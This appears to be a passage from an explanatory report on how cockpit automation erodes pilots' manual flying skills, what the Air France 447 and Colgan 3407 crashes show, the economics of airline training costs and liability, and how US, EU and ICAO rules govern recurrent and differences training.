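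Evidence from other fields applies only loosely to flying. In a 2011 study in the *British Journal of Anaesthesia*, doctors retained a complex procedure for at least a year after one realistic simulator session. But a fixed sequence of emergency steps may be easier to retain than the ability to diagnose an unfamiliar fault in flight.

The thinking skills that seem to fade fastest may be among the cheapest to practise. Bainbridge argued that a very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, and that only training for fast, accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that computer-based simulators could maintain skills such as navigation and fault diagnosis. Pilots could do some of this practice at a desk instead of in a full-flight simulator.

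Pilots need either a realistic simulator or a real flight to practice hand control. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand briefly during each shift, and many airlines allow something similar. But Casner and colleagues think following the flight director by hand probably does not keep a pilot's instrument-reading skills sharp, so pilots would need to turn it off at least sometimes. Haslbeck and Hoermann propose moving pilots between long-haul and short-haul flying more often. This would give them more landings without extra simulator time, but it would complicate rosters and might require pilots to stay qualified on more than one aircraft type.

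More practice helps only if it is the right kind. In the 747 experiment, pilots who said they practised puzzling instrument readings in recurrent training did no better than the others when the instruments failed. Casner and colleagues suspect that the training covers a few familiar failures and does not teach pilots how to approach a new one. Bainbridge had recommended teaching general strategies because pilots cannot rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen.

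Pilots are also poor judges of how much practice they need. Nearly four in five of the pilots in Gillen's study agreed at least somewhat that their basic instrument skills had declined. Yet none doubted that they could fly a set of raw-data manoeuvres, including an engine failure on take-off. When they flew them, the group's average grades were below the required standard. Airlines that rely on pilots to ask for more training may therefore provide it too late.

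The findings on hand control may also become less reassuring with time. They depend on pilots having learned the skill thoroughly at the start, as all 16 Boeing 747 pilots said they had. Casner and colleagues warn that their results may no longer hold if schools reduce this early training. Bainbridge raised a similar concern about industrial plants in 1983, when the people supervising the new automation had once run the plants by hand but their successors would never have done so.

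More recent work has concentrated on remedies. *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills* (Leonidov, 2025) proposes regular manual exercises, in the simulator and on ordinary flights when conditions are safe, and mathematical models of how skill declines. Such a model could help an airline decide how often each pilot should practise, but its accuracy would depend on measured rates of decline, which the studies of working pilots do not supply.

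### The ICAO accident review

Simulator studies cannot show whether weaker pilots cause more crashes. The ICAO panel that surveyed manufacturers about their assumptions also searched accident reports for evidence of this, and found signs of automation dependency in 28 of 77 accidents (36%). The share was higher among more recent accidents.

| Period | Accidents reviewed | With signs of automation dependency | Share |
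|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2009 | 36 | 8 | 22% |
| 2010–2021 | 41 | 20 | 49% |

The panel worked from selected reports, and the way it chose them may account for part of the rise. If the 77 accidents were a random sample, a difference this large would arise by chance only two or three times in 100. The panel also reviewed more accidents from the later 12 years than from the earlier 20, so the table does not show how common such accidents were in either period.

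Investigators use judgement to identify signs of dependency. A flight recorder can show that the speed was falling and nobody corrected it, but not whether that was because the pilots trusted the autothrottle, were tired or were busy with something else. Investigators also changed what they looked for. After Air France 447 in 2009 and Asiana 214 in 2013, they had good reason to ask about automation in cases where earlier investigators might have written "pilot error". Later reports would contain more signs of dependency as a result, even if pilots behaved as before.

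Automation dependency is also different from faded skill, so the review is better evidence about monitoring than about manual flying.

The share of accidents involving automation dependency can rise even if those accidents don't become more frequent. If they stayed as common per flight while all other accidents became 70% less common, their share would rise from 22% to 49% without pilots becoming any more dependent. Something close to this may have happened, because flying became much safer over the period.

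In a 2024 study, Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT estimated that air passengers' risk of death worldwide fell from one in 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one in 13.7 million in 2018–2022. Between 1998–2007 and 2008–2017 alone, it fell by about two-thirds. These figures measure deaths per boarding, not accidents per flight, but they show how quickly the other causes of accidents could have been shrinking.

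The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, reported in 2019 that the rate of loss of control in flight had also fallen, according to AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency*. Loss of control was still the leading cause of fatal accidents, and the association thought poor manual flying had contributed to some of them.

JDA Solutions' *ICAO’s Safety Report’s numbers* (2025) cites ICAO's count of 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, up from 66 in 2023. Ten of the 95 were fatal. One bad year does not reverse several decades of improvement, and the totals do not show how many accidents involved automation or a pilot's lost skill.

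The review also leaves out the flights that automation saved. If an autopilot keeps a tired crew on course, nobody writes an accident report. A complete comparison would count those flights alongside the ones where pilots trusted the automation too much.

### Air France flight 447

Individual accidents can show more directly whether lost skill played a part, and critics of automation cite Air France 447 more often than most accidents. The Airbus A330 crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report in 2012.

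The aircraft was cruising at about 35,000 feet at night, with two first officers in the cockpit while the captain rested. Ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the readings became unreliable. The autopilot and autothrust disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, the degraded mode that was also active in the later loss of AirAsia Indonesia 8501.

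The aircraft was still flying normally. The crew needed to hold a suitable pitch and power setting until the readings recovered about a minute later. Instead, the pilot flying made excessive rolling movements and pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed to nearly 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled. The captain returned to the cockpit while the aircraft was falling, but the crew never recognised the stall or tried to recover from it. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected.

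Haslbeck and colleagues cite the crash as a prominent example of inadequate manual flying skills. The first control inputs fit that description, and they resemble Bainbridge's account of an out-of-practice operator who overcorrects. But this does not show that the pilots' skills had faded, because the BEA found that the two first officers had no training in manual flying at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed at that height. Aircraft handle differently in the thinner air there than they do near the ground, where pilots do most of their manual flying.

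Missing training is therefore the stronger explanation. It also helps explain why the crew did not react to the stall warning. The BEA noted that airline pilots had little exposure to stalls and stall warnings in training, and it recommended regular exercises in stall recovery, including at high altitude.

Cockpit design made the situation harder to understand. The computers rejected the data behind the stall warning when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was still deeply stalled. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning started again, as if the correct action had caused the problem. The flight director also disappeared and reappeared several times, and it sometimes commanded the pilots to raise the nose. The cockpit had no direct display of the angle at which the wings met the air, which would have shown the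 stall.

The BEA examined earlier flights on which Airbus crews had lost their airspeed readings while cruising, and found that those crews had kept control even with this design. Many had not carried out the prescribed procedure, however, so pilots were less reliable at following it than its designers had expected.

Loss of airspeed information was a "major" failure condition, a classification that assumed the crew could deal with it. The BEA concluded that the crew of flight 447 had not responded as assumed, and it called for more work on how crews respond in service. For this failure, the assumption was doubtful even before pilots' skills had time to fade, because their training did not reliably teach them to handle it. The BEA did not attribute the gaps in training to a wish to save money.

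## What training costs, and who bears the loss when it is missing

Training gaps like those of the Air France 447 crew do not necessarily result from cost-cutting. But an airline has a financial reason to train less if training is expensive and other people bear part of the loss when an aircraft crashes. There are figures for both conditions, though some are old.

### The price of a training day

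An airline that sends a pilot on a course pays for the training centre, its simulators and instructors, and the pilot's lodging. It also keeps paying the pilot, who earns the company nothing in the meantime. The FAA's *Labor Cost Factors*, a guide to estimating what new rules would cost, includes all of these items. According to FAA figures from a 2019 review of training providers, an initial type rating on an airliner takes 23 to 25 days and costs $40,000 to $50,000 per pilot in the United States. A survey by an airline trade association found that the average cost in 1995 was nearly the same, after adjustment for inflation.

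Recurrent training takes one to three days twice a year, with at least one simulator session each time. The FAA does not give the cost of this training at airlines. The nearest figure is for business jets, where keeping one crew member qualified on one aircraft type cost $24,627 in 2018 dollars. A large airline that owns its simulators and uses them all day probably spends less per pilot.

Pilots' pay allows a rough estimate of the rest. The Regional Airline Association, which lobbies for the smaller US airlines that feed passengers to the big ones, puts average entry pay at those airlines above $100,000 a year and says senior pilots at large airlines can make $590,000. The association was arguing that pilots are already well paid, so it had a reason to choose high figures. If we assume a pilot works 200 days a year, each day costs the airline between $500 and about $3,000. Two to six days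 of recurrent training a year would then cost between $1,000 and $18,000 in pay alone. For the best-paid captains, salary during a 25-day course would exceed the price of the course.

Someone also has to fly the trips that trainees miss. On the same assumption, one more training day a year for 5,000 pilots takes 5,000 working days, so the airline needs 25 more pilots. Those pilots need training too, and at US airlines each appointment tends to lead to more than one course, because pilots move up by seniority, from first officer to captain and from one aircraft type to the next, and newcomers start at the bottom. In the FAA's worked example, an airline that hires 40 pilots has to run 60 courses if it flies one aircraft type and 180 if it flies four.

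This makes similar aircraft attractive to airlines. A pilot who moves from the 757 to the 767 needs four hours of training, according to the FAA, while the move from the older 737 Classic to the 737NG takes nine days. For 5,000 pilots, nine days each adds up to a year's work for 225 people. Manufacturers can therefore use short training as a selling point, and Boeing's contract with Southwest Airlines for the 737 MAX put a price on the promise of it.

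Pilots' time has become more expensive since the FAA collected its figures. *Meeting The Wave*, a briefing by Heilakka, Rye and colleagues from the consultancy Oliver Wyman, reports that pilot costs have risen faster than airlines' total costs in the regions where pilots were scarcest. It says airlines have changed how they run their training centres, among other departments, to keep pilot costs down. It also describes airlines investing in better simulator scenarios and more individual training. Budget pressure can lead airlines to make training more efficient as well as to cut it.

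### Who pays at each stage

Trainees usually pay for the first and longest stage themselves. ATP Flight School (2026), a large US school, advertises a nine-month programme for beginners at $123,995. According to GAO's *Aviation Workforce* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, a four-year university degree with flight training cost an average of $85,745 in 2021 for in-state students and $138,511 for out-of-state students, which is more than some federal student loans cover. Some airlines and flight schools now jointly run programmes that provide mentoring, a conditional job offer and sometimes help with tuition.

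European trainees are in much the same position. *Effects of Airline Industry Growth on Pilot Training* (Valenta, 2018) compared the list prices of full-time courses. The British average rose by 86%, from €54,400 in 2007 to €101,100 in 2017, while EU consumer prices rose by 14%. The averages come from only a few schools in each country.

Practice differs more at the next stage, the type rating. US airlines commonly put new pilots through it once they are on the payroll. Many European airlines expect recruits to pay for their own, although some offer a discount or cover the whole course if the pilot signs a training bond. After hiring collapsed in 2009, some agencies sold placements at airlines. Valenta reports that newly qualified pilots paid more than €25,000, on top of the type rating, for experience in an airliner's cockpit.

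Airlines normally pay for recurrent training, and they cannot legally roster a pilot who has not done it. It also matters most for maintaining a working pilot's skills, so the question about cost-cutting is mainly about this stage.

### Skill that a rival can hire away

A common explanation for limited training is that an airline may pay to train a pilot and then lose that pilot to a competitor. Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, examined this argument for firms in general and rejected its usual form. He distinguished general training, which makes a worker at least as productive at other firms, from specific training, which is worth more at the firm that provides it. Flying on basic instruments is a general skill that any airline can use. A type rating is useful to every airline that flies that type of aircraft, and knowledge of one company's procedures is mostly specific.

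Becker agreed that a firm in a competitive labour market would not pay for general training. The firm would have to raise the trained worker's wage by the full value of the new skill, or a rival would. But he thought that the training would still happen, because the worker gains from it and will pay. If the worker does not pay the fees directly, the payment takes the form of a lower wage during training:

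wage during training = what the worker could otherwise produce − full cost of the training

If someone could produce $80,000 worth of work in a year (an invented figure) and the training costs $30,000, including lost working time, the wage is $50,000. For specific training, Becker expected the firm and the worker to share the cost, because a firm that paid for all of it would lose its money if the worker quit, as would a worker who paid for it and was then dismissed. Each side's share of the cost would therefore equal its share of the later return.

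Initial pilot training fits this account well, since the skill is general and the trainee pays. In Becker's day, taxpayers often paid instead. He noted that well over 90% of US commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the armed forces, which then lost many of the people they had trained to better-paid civilian jobs.

Becker's solution suits an extra recurrent session badly because it requires the trainee to earn more afterwards. A captain who gets better at flying on raw data does not move up the pay scale, and a rival airline cannot easily see the improvement. The captain also has a much stronger motive than money, which is personal safety. But pilots in Gillen's study overestimated their own instrument flying, and people who think they are competent are unlikely to give up pay for practice.

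The fear of losing pilots does not explain why an airline would hold back on recurrent training either. The benefit of a session fades within months, so the airline gets most of it before the pilot leaves. Senior pilots at large US airlines also have a strong reason to stay, because they would start again at the bottom of a competitor's seniority list. In *Beyond Becker*, a survey of later theories, Acemoglu and Pischke conclude that firms do pay for general training when labour markets are imperfect, and seniority lists clearly make the market for pilots imperfect.

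Regional airlines are more exposed to losing pilots to larger carriers. GAO reports that the large US carriers hired over 15,000 pilots in 2021 and 2022, many of them from the regionals. The regionals raised average first-year pay for first officers from about $52 an hour in 2021 to $93 in 2024, adjusted for inflation, and one offered retention bonuses of up to $150,000. Many of these bonuses had ended by spring 2025, when hiring slowed.

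A training bond deals with the same problem by charging pilots who leave instead of rewarding those who stay. The pilot agrees to work for the airline for a set time or repay part of the cost of the course. Under a three-year bond on a $45,000 type rating, for example, a pilot who left after one year might owe $30,000. The bond protects money the airline has already decided to spend, but it gives the airline no reason to add a session it doesn't think is worth having.

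### The incentive as a formula

An airline that cares only about profit will add training until the cost of the next session equals the saving it can expect from it:

cost of the session = crashes prevented × loss per crash × share of the loss that the airline bears

Society as a whole bears 100% of the loss, so the share of the loss borne is the only term that separates the training that suits the airline from the training that suits everyone.

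In this example with invented numbers, an airline with 5,000 pilots is considering one more simulator session a year. The session would cost $4,000 per pilot, or $20m a year, and would prevent an average of one crash every 50 years. A crash costs society $1.5bn, so the session would save society an average of $30m a year, which is more than it costs. But if the airline bears only 40% of the loss from a crash, it would save just $12m a year, so it declines to add the session.

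| Change to the example | Airline's cost per year | Airline's saving per year | Does it add the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $20m | $12m | No |
| Airline bears 70% of the loss | $20m | $21m | Yes |
| Session costs $2,000 per pilot | $10m | $12m | Yes |
| Session prevents 0.04 crashes a year | $20m | $24m | Yes |
| A crash costs $3bn | $20m | $24m | Yes |

Liability law, insurance and customers' reactions can change the airline's share of the loss. Airlines can reduce the cost of training by using methods such as the desk-based practice that Casner and colleagues recommend for navigation and diagnosis. A regulator can also require the session regardless of the airline's own calculation, with the advantage that competitors must pay for it too.

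The example assumes a large benefit from training. If each of the 5,000 pilots makes 300 flights a year, with two pilots per flight, the airline operates 750,000 flights a year. At the fatal accident rate that Airbus gives for fly-by-wire jets, it would have about 0.03 fatal accidents a year, and the session would have to prevent two-thirds of them to match the example. At the higher rate for the previous generation of aircraft, the session would have to prevent about a fifth. If it prevented only 0.01 crashes a year, it would save society $15m but cost $20m, and the airline would be right to refuse it.

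An airline's refusal to add training does not show that it is pushing costs onto others. An observer would need to know how many crashes the training prevents, and no single airline has enough crashes to measure that.

### What an airline loses

After a crash, an airline can lose the aircraft and future bookings, owe compensation to the victims, and face closer attention from regulators. Borenstein and Zimmerman (1988), in *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation*, point out that insurance covers most of the direct costs but that airlines cannot insure against passengers staying away. If many passengers avoided unsafe airlines, the airline might still bear a large share of the loss.

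Before the United States deregulated its airlines in 1978, a crash had little or no effect on demand for the airline's flights, and the evidence of an effect afterwards was weak. Shareholders lost money, but little compared with the total cost to society. Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, put the average fall in the airline's stock market value at $4.5m, and the temporary loss of demand at about 15% of one month's revenue, or $40m for an average-sized jet airline. Lost revenue overstates the airline's loss, because an airline with fewer passengers also spends less. Even tripled to allow for inflation, the $4.5m is less than 1% of the $1.5bn in the invented example.

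Share prices do not capture the airline's whole share of the loss, because they reflect only what investors expect it to lose after insurance. Airlines together fund the insurer's payment through their premiums. If insurers gave a discount for better training, the airline would benefit financially from the extra session every year, whether or not it had a crash. Insurers have a motive to offer one, since they pay the claims, but they also lack evidence about which sessions prevent crashes. A premium that rises only after an accident returns some of the cost to the airline, but much later.

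More recent research also found that airlines lose value, at least in the short run. Alcaide, Celani and colleagues (2022), in *Mathematical Modeling of the Financial Impact of Air Crashes on Airlines*, studied eight accidents between 2001 and 2015, four of them fatal. They used an event study, which estimates how a share would have moved with the rest of the market and treats any difference from its actual movement as the effect of the event. After fatal accidents, the airline's shares did worse than expected whatever the cause, mostly on the same day. The sample is very small, and the accidents were chosen partly because data on them was available.

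Some of the loss falls on competitors. In the earlier research that Alcaide and colleagues review, the deadliest accidents tended to hurt rival airlines too, while less serious ones could bring them passengers. After the ValuJet crash of 1996, other low-cost airlines lost value and the major airlines gained. An airline that skimps on training may therefore cause losses for similar airlines that trained well.

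Passengers have almost no way to compare airlines' training, so they can do little to correct this by choosing airlines that train better. The transport economist Ian Savage calls safety arguably the most important quality of commercial aviation, but says airlines rarely compete on it openly. An airline that pays for extra simulator time cannot easily raise fares to cover it.

Losses are not always this mild. Malaysia Airlines lost two aircraft in 2014, flights MH370 and MH17, and *The Influence of Aviation Disasters on Engine Manufacturers* (Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues, 2021) attributes the airline's nationalisation to those losses. Neither was a typical training accident, since one aircraft disappeared and a missile destroyed the other. But the case shows that airlines face a small chance of ruin that an average of $4.5m does not reveal, and a cautious board may give that chance more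 weight than the average would suggest.

### What a manufacturer loses

Aircraft manufacturers influence training through the design of the aircraft and the courses they propose for it, and a crash affects them differently. On average, Alcaide and colleagues found no fall in manufacturers' shares beyond the normal movement of the market, but the loss depends on whether the manufacturer is blamed. In *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety*, Chalk (1987) found that manufacturers lost an average of $21.3m in value after fatal crashes that raised doubts about the aircraft. Lawsuits and regulation did not account for all of the loss, so customers and investors were apparently penalizing the manufacturer too. According to the review by Alcaide and colleagues, Chalk found practically no loss where the crash had nothing to do with the manufacturer.

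If this pattern holds, a manufacturer loses much less when investigators blame the pilots than when they blame the design. It therefore has less reason to worry about an aircraft being too demanding for its pilots, as long as the resulting accidents look like pilot error.

Boeing's recent losses have been far larger. Airport Technology, a trade publication, put the fall in Boeing's market value after the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crash of 2019 at nearly $29bn, far more than any plausible estimate of the harm done by one crash. Investors were also allowing for the grounded fleet and possible damage to Boeing's reputation. Some of that was not a loss to society, because an order that Boeing loses may go to Airbus. A firm's private loss can therefore exceed the social cost, and when it does, the firm has more than enough incentive to prevent the crash if it sees the danger in time.

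Investors sometimes sell shares before they know who was at fault for a crash. Boeing's shares fell by more than 5% after the Air India crash of June 2025, before officials had named any cause (Fortune, 2025). Akyildirim and colleagues found that engine makers' shares fell by an average of 1.64% in one day after accidents to aircraft with their engines, whether or not an engine was to blame. The companies trailed the market by over 6.5% in the following six months, but the one-day figure is better evidence because many other things can move a share price in half a year.

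If a company's shares fall even after accidents it did not cause, it has some reason to prevent every accident involving its products, including those that better-trained pilots would have avoided. It has less reason if the shares recover once investigators clear it, because the fall then reflected only the chance that it was at fault.

A safety failure at one company can also hurt others. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight, and nobody died. *The “Blowout Effect”* (2025) puts the combined loss of 19 aviation companies at $27bn, or nearly 5% of their market value. Every airline among them lost value although none was at fault, and those losses do not appear in the accounts of the company responsible. This is one event, however, and other news may have moved the same shares.

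### Rare crashes and short careers

Even an airline that bore most of the loss might train too little, because the people who decide may have left before a crash happens. In the invented example, a chief executive who stays for five years and approves the session spends $100m for about a 10% chance of preventing a crash in that time. Nine times out of ten, an executive who refuses the session will see only the saving, and may honestly conclude that the session was unnecessary.

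Shareholders may not look any further ahead. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large movements in airline share prices after accidents. They argued that these movements give no direct motivation to improve safety, because they reflect the use of airline stocks as short-term investments. A sharp fall that soon reverses would cost a long-term owner little. Their argument conflicts with Chalk's view that market forces help keep aircraft safe, though Chalk studied manufacturers, not airlines.

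Limited liability reduces the share further, because shareholders can lose only what they have invested. If an airline is worth $300m and its insurance does not fully cover a $1.5bn loss, victims and others bear whatever remains after the company has failed. An airline close to bankruptcy has the least to lose and most needs savings, although the studies that Akyildirim and colleagues cite have mixed findings on whether less profitable airlines are less safe.

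But people in aviation do not think only of profit. Managers fly on their own airline's aircraft, and few would knowingly trade lives for a smaller training budget. The formula applies better to choices that nobody sees as such a trade, such as leaving the syllabus unchanged for another year.

### A training rule with a price

The closest real counterpart to the example is a 2013 US rule that followed the 2009 Colgan Air crash near Buffalo. The rule added training in stalls, upsets and crosswinds, and gave airlines five years to comply. According to AVweb's *FAA Issues Final Pilot Training Rule*, the FAA estimated the cost at up to $354m and the benefits at $689m.

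On those figures, an airline would have gained from adding the training voluntarily if it bore more than about 51% of the losses. Estimates of this kind normally count passengers' lives, and an airline bears only part of that loss, although AVweb describes the benefits as the industry's. Some airlines may already have been doing part of what the rule required, so the rule does not prove that they had refused to train. The estimate of benefits also depends on a forecast of crashes that nobody can check.

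Opponents of such rules also object on safety grounds. The Cato Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, warns that expensive air safety rules raise fares and push travellers onto the roads, where the risk of death is much higher. The effect depends on the size of the fare increase. If the airline in the example carries 100 passengers on each of its 750,000 flights, the extra session costs about 27 cents per passenger, which would lead very few people to drive instead. The argument is stronger when applied to the combined cost of many rules.

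## What the rules on pilot training require

If training rules required as much practice as pilots need to remain a good backup to automation, they could remove most of an airline's incentive to cut training costs, because its competitors would have to follow the same rules. The current rules require regular training and frequent checks, but very little flying by hand.

### Intervals and checks

US airlines fly under Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations. Its training rules, *Subpart N—Training Program* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of the regulations), require each airline to write a training programme and get FAA approval for it. Recurrent training for jet pilots must include 24 hours of ground instruction, though the FAA may accept less if the airline shows that circumstances justify it. The rules set no minimum number of recurrent hours in an aircraft or simulator.

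The rules set how often a pilot must pass a check. According to LegalFix's copy of *§ 121.441*, a captain must have passed a proficiency check in the past 12 months and, in the past six months, either another check or a simulator course. The course gives each pilot at least four hours at the controls. For a first officer, both intervals are twice as long. Passing a check can also replace much of the recurrent flight training, so an airline can meet part of the training requirement by testing its pilots instead of teaching them.

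ICAO's Annex 6 sets the international minimum, and a country that departs from it is supposed to notify ICAO. The EU's rules are in Regulation 965/2012, on air operations, and in a separate regulation on pilots' licences.

| | United States (standard rules) | European Union (standard rules) | ICAO minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | A check every 12 months, plus a check or simulator course every 6 | A check every 6 months | Two checks a year |
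| First officer | A check every 24 months, plus a check or simulator course every 12 | A check every 6 months | Two checks a year |
| Recent flying | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days | Three take-offs, approaches and landings in 90 days | Three take-offs and landings in 90 days |

Under the standard rules, a European first officer faces about four checks in the time that an American one must pass one check and take one simulator course. The gap is smaller in practice because many US airlines use an approved alternative to the standard US rules.

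The rule on recent flying is a weak guarantee of practice. Under eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification*, a pilot can make all three required take-offs and landings in a simulator, and the text does not mention hand-flying. Pilots who miss the deadline must make three more while a check pilot observes, including a take-off with a simulated engine failure and an instrument approach in the lowest visibility the airline may use.

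Three landings in 90 days is not much practice, even when pilots fly them entirely by hand. Haslbeck and colleagues tested long-haul captains who had been making more than three times as many landings, and a quarter of the captains still fell short of the licensing standard.

### Hand-flying in rules and in advice

The binding US requirement for manual flying is a set of six exercises, including stalls, upsets and unreliable airspeed. eCFR's *§ 121.423 Pilots* requires pilots to repeat five of them every 24 months and the sixth, recovery from a bounced landing, every 36, in one of the more realistic classes of full-flight simulator. An airline that documents a shortage of simulator time may ask the FAA for permission to train another way for up to 12 months at a time. A proficiency check does not replace these exercises.

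Two years is six times as long as the break after which pilots' thinking skills had faded in the 1971 experiment. Those pilots had stopped flying altogether. Airline pilots keep flying but almost never meet false airspeed readings at work, so the simulator session may be their only practice at handling them. EASA's guidance is no stricter on this point. It expects some upset training every year but lets airlines spread the full set of exercises over three years.

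The law requires only a few moments of manual flying on ordinary flights. US pilots may not engage the autopilot below 500 feet after take-off unless the FAA has approved a lower height, and a jet passes 500 feet within seconds. Other requirements limit manual flying. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), from the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, notes that aircraft above 29,000 feet fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, and that airlines have to use the autopilot to keep to that spacing. Pilots therefore get almost no manual practice at the heights where the crew of Air France 447 lost control.

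For the rest, the FAA relies on advice. In January 2013 it sent airlines a safety alert encouraging them to let pilots fly by hand in training and on regular flights, and it sent another in 2017. Its 2022 circular on flight path management gives far more detail about what to practise and how. EASA published similar advice in a 2013 bulletin. An airline that ignores this advice breaks no rule, so an inspector can raise the matter with its managers but cannot require them to follow it.

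### Differences training and its five levels

Under separate rules, US airlines must give pilots differences training when the FAA finds it necessary. An FAA advisory circular sets out five levels of this training and the method for choosing between them.

| Level | What the pilot needs | Typical training |
|---|---|---|
| A | To read about the differences | A bulletin or revised manual pages |
| B | To have them explained | A computer course, a video or a lecture |
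| C | To practise with a particular system | A trainer that reproduces that system |
| D | To practise particular manoeuvres | A fixed cockpit device that can simulate flight |
| E | To practise the whole task | A full-flight simulator or the aircraft |

Simulators are graded on a separate letter scale, which also starts at A. A "Level C simulator" is highly realistic, but Level C training does not require a full-flight simulator.

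The manufacturer first lists every difference between the old variant and the new one, describes how each affects handling or procedures, and proposes a training level. A Flight Standardization Board, a group of FAA pilots and inspectors that evaluates the aircraft, then decides whether the proposal is adequate. The Board's published report sets the minimum training for US airlines. Each airline writes its own course, which can exceed that minimum and must be approved by its local FAA inspectors.

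The tests depend on how different the variants are. If they seem to work the same way from the pilot's seat, the board can confirm this with a fairly limited comparison. For larger differences, pilots who know the older variant fly the same manoeuvres in both, without any training on the new one. If the new variant handles too differently for them to fly it safely, it fails the test. In another test, pilots take the proposed course and are then checked in the new variant. When a variant fails these comparisons, the manufacturer has to validate a full training course, and pilots need Level E training or a new type rating.

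Such tests are a good way to find out whether a pilot can fly the new variant when it works. They are less suited to rare failures, because the board can try only a few and has to know which ones to try. Boeing obtained Level B for the 737 MAX through this process. In an investigation that began with whistleblowers' complaints in 2019, the Senate Commerce Committee found that some of the regulator's inspectors on the board that evaluated the MAX had not had enough training.

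A board that accepts too low a level lowers the minimum for every US airline that flies the aircraft, whereas an airline that trims a course affects its own pilots. The manufacturer also knows far more about the aircraft than the board does, and it sells more aircraft if the level is low. In Europe, too, the manufacturer writes the first draft of the equivalent training data, which EASA approves as part of certifying the aircraft. Part of that data is binding on airlines.

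### Colgan Air 3407

Much of the current US law on pilot training stems from the crash of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, on 12 February 2009. The aircraft was approaching the city on autopilot, and its pilots did not notice that it was losing speed. *FAA Failing to Ensure Airline Pilots Retain Flying Skills, Report Shows*, an Associated Press story reprinted by 50SkyShades, says investigators found that the stick shaker startled the captain, who pulled back on the controls when he should have lowered the nose. The aircraft stalled and fell on a house, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground.

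The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that pilots needed specific training in monitoring. It also criticised the industry's stall training, which taught pilots to respond to an approaching stall but not to recover from a full one. The FAA already knew of both problems. In January 2009, a month before the crash, it had proposed an overhaul of airline training that included special training in hazards such as loss of control. The crash added pressure from the victims' families and Congress.

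Congress responded with the Airline Safety and Federal Aviation Administration Extension Act of 2010, which ordered the FAA to complete the training rule and require training in stalls and upsets. The Act also required first officers to hold an airline transport pilot certificate, as captains already did, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. Until then, a first officer could start at an airline with a commercial licence and about 250 hours. Under the Act, the FAA lets former military pilots qualify with 750 hours and graduates of approved aviation degree programmes with 1,000.

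A later rule, *Pilot Professional Development*, published in the Federal Register in 2020, added leadership and mentoring training for captains, who now repeat it every three years.

### Whether hours measure skill

The 1,500-hour rule would not have kept the Colgan crew out of the cockpit, which is the strongest fact against it. The captain had more than 3,000 hours and the first officer more than 2,000. Critics add that almost any kind of flying counts. Many young Americans build their hours by teaching beginners in light aircraft, often in good weather, and may forget some of what they learned about flying on instruments as part of a crew. European airlines hire first officers with around 200 hours, straight from courses designed for airline work, and are not obviously less safe.

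The rule's defenders include the main US pilots' union and families of the Colgan victims. They argue that pilots learn judgement by being in command, meeting bad weather and dealing with small emergencies alone, and that no school course can replace this experience. Hours are also easy to verify, whereas a flying school that wants a high pass rate might well be too lenient in judging competence.

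Defenders often cite the US safety record too. After the Colgan crash, US passenger airlines went almost 16 years without another accident on that scale, until a regional jet and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025. But better stall training, safer equipment and wider sharing of flight data arrived in the same period, so the record cannot show what the hours contributed.

Research on working pilots favours the critics, at least on manual flying, because recent practice predicted skill better than career hours did. But those pilots all had well over 1,500 hours, so the studies do not compare pilots with 250 hours to pilots with 1,500. Pilots may well learn more in their first thousand hours than in their tenth thousand.

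The rule's bigger limitation for the human backup is that it applies only once, at the start of a career. A captain with 15,000 hours who has barely flown by hand this year still meets it. The rule also costs airlines little directly, since trainees usually build the hours at their own expense or in low-paid jobs. Airlines do pay indirectly when pilots become scarce and wages rise, which helps explain why regional airlines have lobbied against the rule and pilots' unions have lobbied for it.

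### The 2013 rule and its price

The FAA published the final version of the training overhaul in the Federal Register in November 2013 as *Qualification, Service, and Use of Crewmembers and Aircraft Dispatchers*. The rule created the six hand-flown exercises and required airlines to track pilots who fail checks and give them remedial training. Airlines had until March 2019 to comply, partly because many simulators could not reproduce a full stall convincingly. The Flight Safety Foundation noted that the FAA was presuming the technology would be ready in time.

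The new material added only two hours of classroom time to initial ground training and 30 minutes to recurrent ground training, besides the simulator work.

The FAA's estimate of the benefits, $689m, was about twice its highest estimate of the cost. With that margin, a stricter rule might also have passed. But US agencies normally have to show that a major rule's benefits justify its costs, and they are expected to look at the alternatives. A package can pass this test as a whole and still lose some of its parts, as in this example with invented figures:

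| Part of the rule | Cost | Benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stall recovery | $100m | $300m | $200m |
| Hand-flown arrivals | $100m | $150m | $50m |
| One more simulator session a year | $200m | $150m | −$50m |

All three parts together cost $400m and bring $600m in benefits, a net gain of $200m. Without the extra session the net gain rises to $250m, so an economist would advise the agency to drop it, which is good advice if the figures are right. But if the session would really bring $250m in benefits, dropping it costs society $50m, and nobody will ever see the crash it would have prevented.

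The benefits of training are hard to estimate. Analysts usually go through past accidents, judge how likely the training would have been to prevent each one, and put a value on the lives saved. An estimate based on US accidents would leave out Air France 447. This method also gives no value to preserving a skill whose loss has not yet caused a crash, even if many pilots have lost it. The estimated benefits shrink as flying becomes safer, because there are fewer accidents to prevent. Airlines' costs, by contrast, are easy to document, and airlines have a strong incentive to send the FAA the details.

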